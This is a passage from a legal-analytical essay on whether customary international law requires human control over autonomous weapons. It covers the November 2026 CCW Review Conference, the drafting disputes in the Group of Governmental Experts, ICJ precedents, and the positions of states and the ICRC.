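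British diplomats have been cautious about turning the principle of human control into law. In 2023 Britain joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles for the Geneva talks. These would have prohibited autonomous weapons that nobody could use in accordance with humanitarian law, a ban that largely repeats existing law. Britain also accepted the mandate that the CCW's parties gave the Group of Governmental Experts that year. The mandate, as the chair reminded delegates in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, is to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether any new text would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else. Britain can thus support human control without saying that it is, or should become, a legal duty.

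### What armed forces do

These governments' conduct might show whether they follow their stated policies. The Associated Press reported that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in some conflict zones but are not yet widespread. Important facts about the best-known cases from 2025 and 2026 remain uncertain.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian airbases with drones smuggled into Russia in lorries. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the attack involved 117 drones and as many operators. According to the SBU, some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and their warheads went off automatically when they reached the designated targets. People had evidently chosen the targets beforehand and were flying at least some of the drones. No one has confirmed how many drones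 finished the attack without a signal, or whether software ever had to choose between aircraft.

The same month, Ukrainian military intelligence said a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. On that account, a person chooses where to send the drone and its software selects what to hit, which is much closer to the weapons that campaigners fear. But the account comes from Russia's enemy, and even if it is right about the drone's capabilities, it does not establish what happened in any particular strike.

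The United States is preparing to use autonomous systems on a larger scale. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the Pentagon's drone efforts. Two months later, Vincent (2026) reported new guidance on setting it up (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The programme shows that the US military expects autonomy to be important, but it does not show how much operators will leave to software.

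Some of the hardest cases may not involve autonomous weapons. If software recommends targets and an officer approves them, a person formally makes every decision. But an officer with only seconds for each decision may exercise less judgment than a commander who carefully plans an autonomous drone's mission. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026).

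Proof that a state had used a weapon with no human control would not by itself show that the state believed it was acting lawfully. Governments sometimes break rules they accept, especially in wartime and in secret. They may also dispute that human control was absent. Ukraine could say that choosing the target before launch is human control, in which case the airbase attack would comply with all but the strictest version of the rule.

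A government's statements about its conduct are more revealing. If Russia acknowledged that the V2U chose its own targets and argued that the law allowed this, sceptics would have direct evidence of a legal belief. Officials tend to say the opposite, as the US official did in insisting that a human is always in the loop. Such assurances slightly weaken the sceptics' case because they suggest that governments find uncontrolled weapons hard to defend in public, though this may reflect embarrassment rather than a sense of legal obligation.

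### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's parties review the treaty about every five years. At their Seventh Review Conference, they had to decide what should follow the expert group's work. The conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and overran into the morning of 21 November.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, an addition to the CCW that binds the states that join it. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

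Stop Killer Robots made its count of 98 supporters halfway through the conference. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) described them more cautiously, as states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one. On the opening day, the campaign had counted 130 supporters, according to Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). That figure was probably higher because it included states that had declared their support elsewhere. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots put the number of opponents at only about a dozen.

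The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding text, according to The Science Diplomat. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later resisted negotiations of any kind. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the majority's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. His account favours the majority, and parts of it about the closed meetings are second-hand.

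One dispute central to the argument over custom was about a sentence under which the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and would add rules only "where necessary". To codify is to write down law that already exists. Such a text could have supported the view that humanitarian law already requires some human control, but it would also have suited governments that think nothing needs to be added. The majority had wanted a mandate that clearly allowed new prohibitions.

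On Friday the proposal became one for a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. It was then reduced to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states were still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations. An hour and a half later, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

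Under the final mandate, states are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The parties left the instrument's legal status undecided. They could still adopt a binding protocol, but any one of them could block it. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from major arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

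Sceptics say the conference confirmed that some of the leading military powers will not accept even a commitment to negotiate new rules, let alone a duty that already binds them. The conference is less direct evidence against a rule than this suggests. A delegation without instructions has expressed no view of the law, and a state can refuse to negotiate a treaty because it thinks existing law is already strict enough.

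Supporters of a treaty reply that the CCW's consensus rule hides the broad majority on their side. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that the rule had overridden the majority and produced an "empty agreement". The final mandate does show only what the most reluctant governments would accept. A vote would probably have shown much wider support for negotiations, but not a belief that human control was already the law.

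## The legal tests that divide the two sides

Advocates and sceptics mostly agree about what governments have said, but they disagree about how the law of custom applies to those statements. They dispute what a request for a treaty proves, how much the military powers' objections count, how precise a rule has to be, and whether existing duties already require human control.

### Does a call for a treaty show that a rule exists?

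In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised the General Assembly on whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some states argued that a long series of Assembly resolutions showed that using them was illegal. The Court accepted that resolutions can be evidence of a rule, depending on what they say and how they were adopted, and that a series of them may show opinio juris developing gradually. But many states had voted against several of these resolutions or abstained, so the Court treated them as a sign of "deep concern", not as proof of a prohibition.

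The UN General Assembly has been much less divided over autonomous weapons than it was over nuclear weapons. When it first declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal, in 1961, 55 states voted in favour, 20 voted against and 26 abstained. Only six opposed the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. But that resolution is weaker in content, because the Assembly has never declared that using weapons without human control breaks international law, as it did for nuclear weapons.

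Another part of the 1996 opinion supports the sceptics. The Court noted that the UN General Assembly had applied general rules of customary law to nuclear weapons in 1961, and inferred that the Assembly knew of no specific rule to cite instead. In 2025 the Assembly affirmed that international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, "applies in relation to autonomous weapons systems". Sceptics can draw the same inference from this, though governments may also rely on general rules because they cannot agree on how to word a specific one.

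Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, a provision in a resolution adopted by the UN or an intergovernmental conference reflects custom only if it corresponds to a general practice that states accept as law.

Advocates can fairly reply that asking for a treaty does not prove that no customary rule exists. In 1946 the General Assembly affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law and, in the same resolution, asked for work on a convention against it. Governments often want a treaty to define a rule more precisely or to enforce it. But the Assembly also stated that the rule already existed, so advocates of human control need a comparable statement.

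The best candidate is the clause in which the ECOWAS representatives at Freetown called meaningful human control "critical for upholding ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations". The representatives came from an organisation of 15 states and met at an intergovernmental conference, so the clause is evidence of what those governments thought. However, it covers only those 15 states, and three of them (Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger) had already announced that they were leaving the organisation.

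The lawyer would then note that the representatives treated meaningful human control as a means of meeting other obligations, ethical and humanitarian as well as legal. They did not write that the law requires such control. They were also expressing concern about the "potential use" of autonomous weapons, not accusing any state of a violation.

The representatives' meaning is clearer elsewhere in the communiqué, where they warned about these weapons spreading "in the absence of specific international regulation". Governments that thought custom already required human control would probably have mentioned it there.

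The communiqué counts as verbal practice, but a lawyer would also look for a military manual that includes the duty, a protest against another state's weapon, or a decision to give up a weapon because the law required it. The communiqué refers to none of these. The clause is therefore reasonable evidence that West African governments think obeying existing law requires some human control, but poor evidence of a separate duty.

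An advocate could still rely on the Court's remark about a series of resolutions. Between 2023 and 2025, the Assembly went from asking for views on the role of humans to stressing the importance of that role. This moves its wording slightly towards the language of obligation, but the Assembly would have to go much further.

### Can the military powers block the rule?

The idea of specially affected states comes from the Court's 1969 judgment in *North Sea Continental Shelf*. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by equidistance, a method set out in a treaty that Germany had signed but not ratified. They argued that the method had become customary law and so bound Germany anyway. The Court disagreed. It said a treaty rule could become custom quite quickly, but only if practice, "including that of States whose interests are specially affected", was extensive and virtually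 uniform.

For a rule about the seabed, the "specially affected" states are presumably those with coastlines. The International Court of Justice did not explain how to identify them in other fields, and governments have adopted criteria that suit their own interests. In a 2007 US reply to the ICRC's study of customary humanitarian law, John Bellinger of the State Department and William Haynes of the Defense Department complained that the study gave the practice of states with little experience of war the same weight as that of states with a great deal. They wanted to reserve special status for states with a "distinctive history of participation" in armed conflict. On that view, American, Russian and Israeli objections to a human control rule would be very hard to overcome.

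The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (2018) that the doctrine cannot consistently favour only the states that carry out the conduct, because states likely to suffer it also have interests at stake. He concludes that a coherent version would give countries in the Global South more influence over custom than the United States would accept. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen took a similar view in his dissent from the 1996 opinion, arguing that the test should depend on the consequences of using a weapon and not on who owns it.

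Heller's reading would change the list considerably. Libya would be on it if the UN panel was right about the Kargu-2, and Ukraine would qualify as both a user and a target of drones. West African governments would also have a claim. At Freetown they said that poorly regulated arms traffic had worsened conflict and terrorism, and they feared that autonomous weapons would reach armed groups.

The International Law Commission supports Heller to the extent that it says "specially affected" does not refer to a state's relative power. But his argument only adds states to the list of those specially affected. The countries that build and use autonomous weapons remain on it, so an advocate of custom still has to explain their opposition. The 1996 opinion is discouraging for that advocate because the Court thought that continued reliance on nuclear deterrence hampered the emergence of a ban, even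 without calling the nuclear powers specially affected.

If enough states reject a proposed rule, it never forms and binds nobody. A persistent objector exempts only itself and accepts that the rule may bind other states. It must object clearly while the rule is forming, make its objection known to other states, and maintain it. In *Fisheries*, the Court added that the ten-mile limit could not have applied to Norway in any case, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast.

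Turkey has protected its position more carefully than most states. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, it told the expert group that it accepted the clauses containing the word "must" only as reflecting each state's existing obligations, and not as "an acknowledgement that they reflect settled rules of customary international law". The US record is less clear. The United States has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" for years, but that is not quite the same as objecting to a duty, and it also voted for the Assembly's first two resolutions.

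If the United States, Russia, Israel and Turkey all qualified as persistent objectors, they would be exempt from a customary rule, which would then bind mainly states that have no such weapons. If the objectors included most of the states with relevant practice, it would be hard to say that a general practice existed.

### Is the content definite enough?

In *North Sea Continental Shelf* the Court also said that a provision can become custom only if it has a "fundamentally norm-creating character". It doubted that the equidistance rule had this character, partly because states still disagreed about the exceptions to it. Sceptics can raise the same doubt about human control, because states do not agree on what the human must do.

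"Involvement" is the least demanding of the terms in use. The officer who launches the drone towards the road is involved in the strike, whatever happens next. "Judgment" requires someone to assess the attack, and "control" also requires the means to act on that assessment. Pakistan explained the difference between judgment and control to the expert group in 2025, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21. On Pakistan's account, human judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether civilian harm would be excessive. Human control is the ability to carry out that decision by starting, stopping or changing the attack.

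States avoided the choice in 2019, when they endorsed 11 guiding principles for the Geneva talks. They agreed that human responsibility for decisions on using weapons "must be retained", but only that "human-machine interaction" *should* ensure compliance with the law. That interaction could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles mention control only when referring to a responsible chain of human command. A later text, summarised in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, went a little further by providing that states "shall ensure" that an operator or commander exercises judgment over the operational context, including by constraining the weapon's task.

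The most ambitious wording, in a November 2024 draft, would have barred systems without context-appropriate human control and judgment, according to Digital Watch. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 had no such ban, only a softer sentence that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law. Under that draft, states "should" ensure this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, among other measures.

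In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack human control, and added that the substance mattered more than the exact term. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that, at about the same time, the chair moved the draft's sentence on judgment and control from the part about existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. This gave control more prominence, but made it harder to argue that the sentence simply restated the law.

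The last session, in September 2026, was largely a dispute about word order. The chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Israel supported the change, according to a United Nations transcript, because the old phrase could be read to mean that someone must control the weapon continuously. Britain agreed, and said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls armed forces use. Pakistan objected that the new order "invites the reading" that a machine could control itself. Norway also disliked the change, and called even "human judgment and control" a major concession, but would accept it if the rest of the text made up for it.

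Norway and Pakistan worried more about what would follow the phrase. Under the chair's proposal, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Pakistan feared that a state could meet this condition by deciding in good faith before launch that the attack would be lawful, even if no one could then limit what the weapon did. Ireland wanted humans to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Singapore answered that this was impossible for air defences, which may have only seconds to respond.

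Delegates eventually changed the order of the words and cut several safeguards. One of these, in the December 2025 wording, banned the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Hankyoreh 21 reports that Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited", arguing that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm but does not require foreseeing a weapon's effects before using it. The United States called the clause redundant. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without being questioned and fully reflected existing law.

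The cap on the number of engagements was also dropped, along with a requirement that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Another United Nations transcript shows that the chair had tried to save that requirement by rewording it. Presenting the final report a week later, he described what remained as a requirement of control and human judgment "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict" (United Nations). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

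States still agree on a few points: people remain responsible for attacks, nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and complying takes some control and human judgment. Even the wording Israel proposed in September stated that control and judgment "are needed".

Advocates can add that customary law already includes open standards. The duty to take feasible precautions is one, and so is proportionality, even though commanders disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive. The vagueness of "control" therefore does not prevent it from becoming a customary rule. But states agree that proportionality is a duty and disagree about whether control is one, which better drafting would not resolve. Israel told the same session that judgment and control are "not themselves a standalone rule" but merely possible ways of complying with other rules.

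### Does existing law already require control?

ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* makes the most careful argument that existing law requires human control over the use of force. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike. Sensors trigger the strike when something matches a general target profile. The paper argues that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions require people to judge particular attacks in their circumstances, and that people cannot delegate this judgment to a machine.

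According to the ICRC, a commander must therefore assess every possible strike in advance. Before launching the drone, the officer would have to be satisfied that, for as long as it keeps searching, it would be lawful to attack anything on that road that might match the profile. That means allowing for foreseeable changes, such as refugees starting to use the road. This becomes harder as the search area and duration increase, so in practice the officer can comply only by limiting both.

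The type of target also matters. A missile or a warship is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian bus is one only while it carries troops, and a sensor may not detect the change. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded gains protection at once. A weapon whose functioning changes after launch through machine learning may be unlawful in itself if nobody can limit its effects.

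In September 2026 the ICRC told the expert group that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon (United Nations). It does require humans to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, which the ICRC regards as existing law, not a new standard. An officer who set tight limits before launch could meet that requirement even if the radio link then failed.

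Israel said that the law prescribes an outcome, a lawful attack, and does not require a human determination for each use. Norway pointed to the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which can require attackers to reassess as circumstances change. It argued that if the law calls for a new judgment during an attack, someone must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that point. Armed forces lawfully fire shells and missiles that nobody can recall, which is a difficulty for Norway's argument. But a shell lands within minutes at most, while a drone that searches for an hour leaves much more time for the facts to change.

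The ICRC's description of current practice offers limited support for a customary rule. Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. But the ICRC presents these limits as ways of complying with the law and does not claim that states feel bound to supervise. It also counts mines, which nobody supervises, as autonomous weapons.

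The ICRC wants a treaty even though it claims that existing law already requires control over the effects of weapons. It wants one partly for clarity, because developers and commanders need to know what the general duties mean for a particular weapon, and because it sees armed forces loosening the limits they have observed so far. It also wants rules that the law does not yet contain. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to military objectives by nature, so that the text "does not merely restate" humanitarian law. There is precedent for acting early, since states banned blinding laser weapons before armies had widely used them. Asking for new rules is consistent with the ICRC's claim about control over effects, but by asking, the ICRC also concedes that existing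 law requires no more than that.

Human Rights Watch tries to go further by invoking the Martens clause. Where treaties are silent, the clause leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". It can therefore apply to new technology before states have agreed on a specific treaty. *Heed the Call* (2018), a Human Rights Watch report, argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate the principles of humanity because machines cannot feel compassion or respect human dignity. It also argues that they would violate the dictates of public conscience, citing opposition in opinion polls and in statements by governments, scientists and religious leaders.

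Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit anything by itself. On a cautious reading, it only prevents states from arguing that anything not forbidden by a treaty is lawful. Both sides can cite the 1996 opinion. The Court called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology, but used it to confirm that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons and did not derive a ban from it. The ICRC left the clause out of its position paper.

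Sceptics can simply reply, without denying that humanity and conscience matter, that humanitarian law binds commanders but does not prescribe how they control a weapon. On this view, a commander who sends out a weapon without knowing what it will hit may well break the law by attacking indiscriminately or failing to take precautions, but does not breach a separate rule requiring human control.
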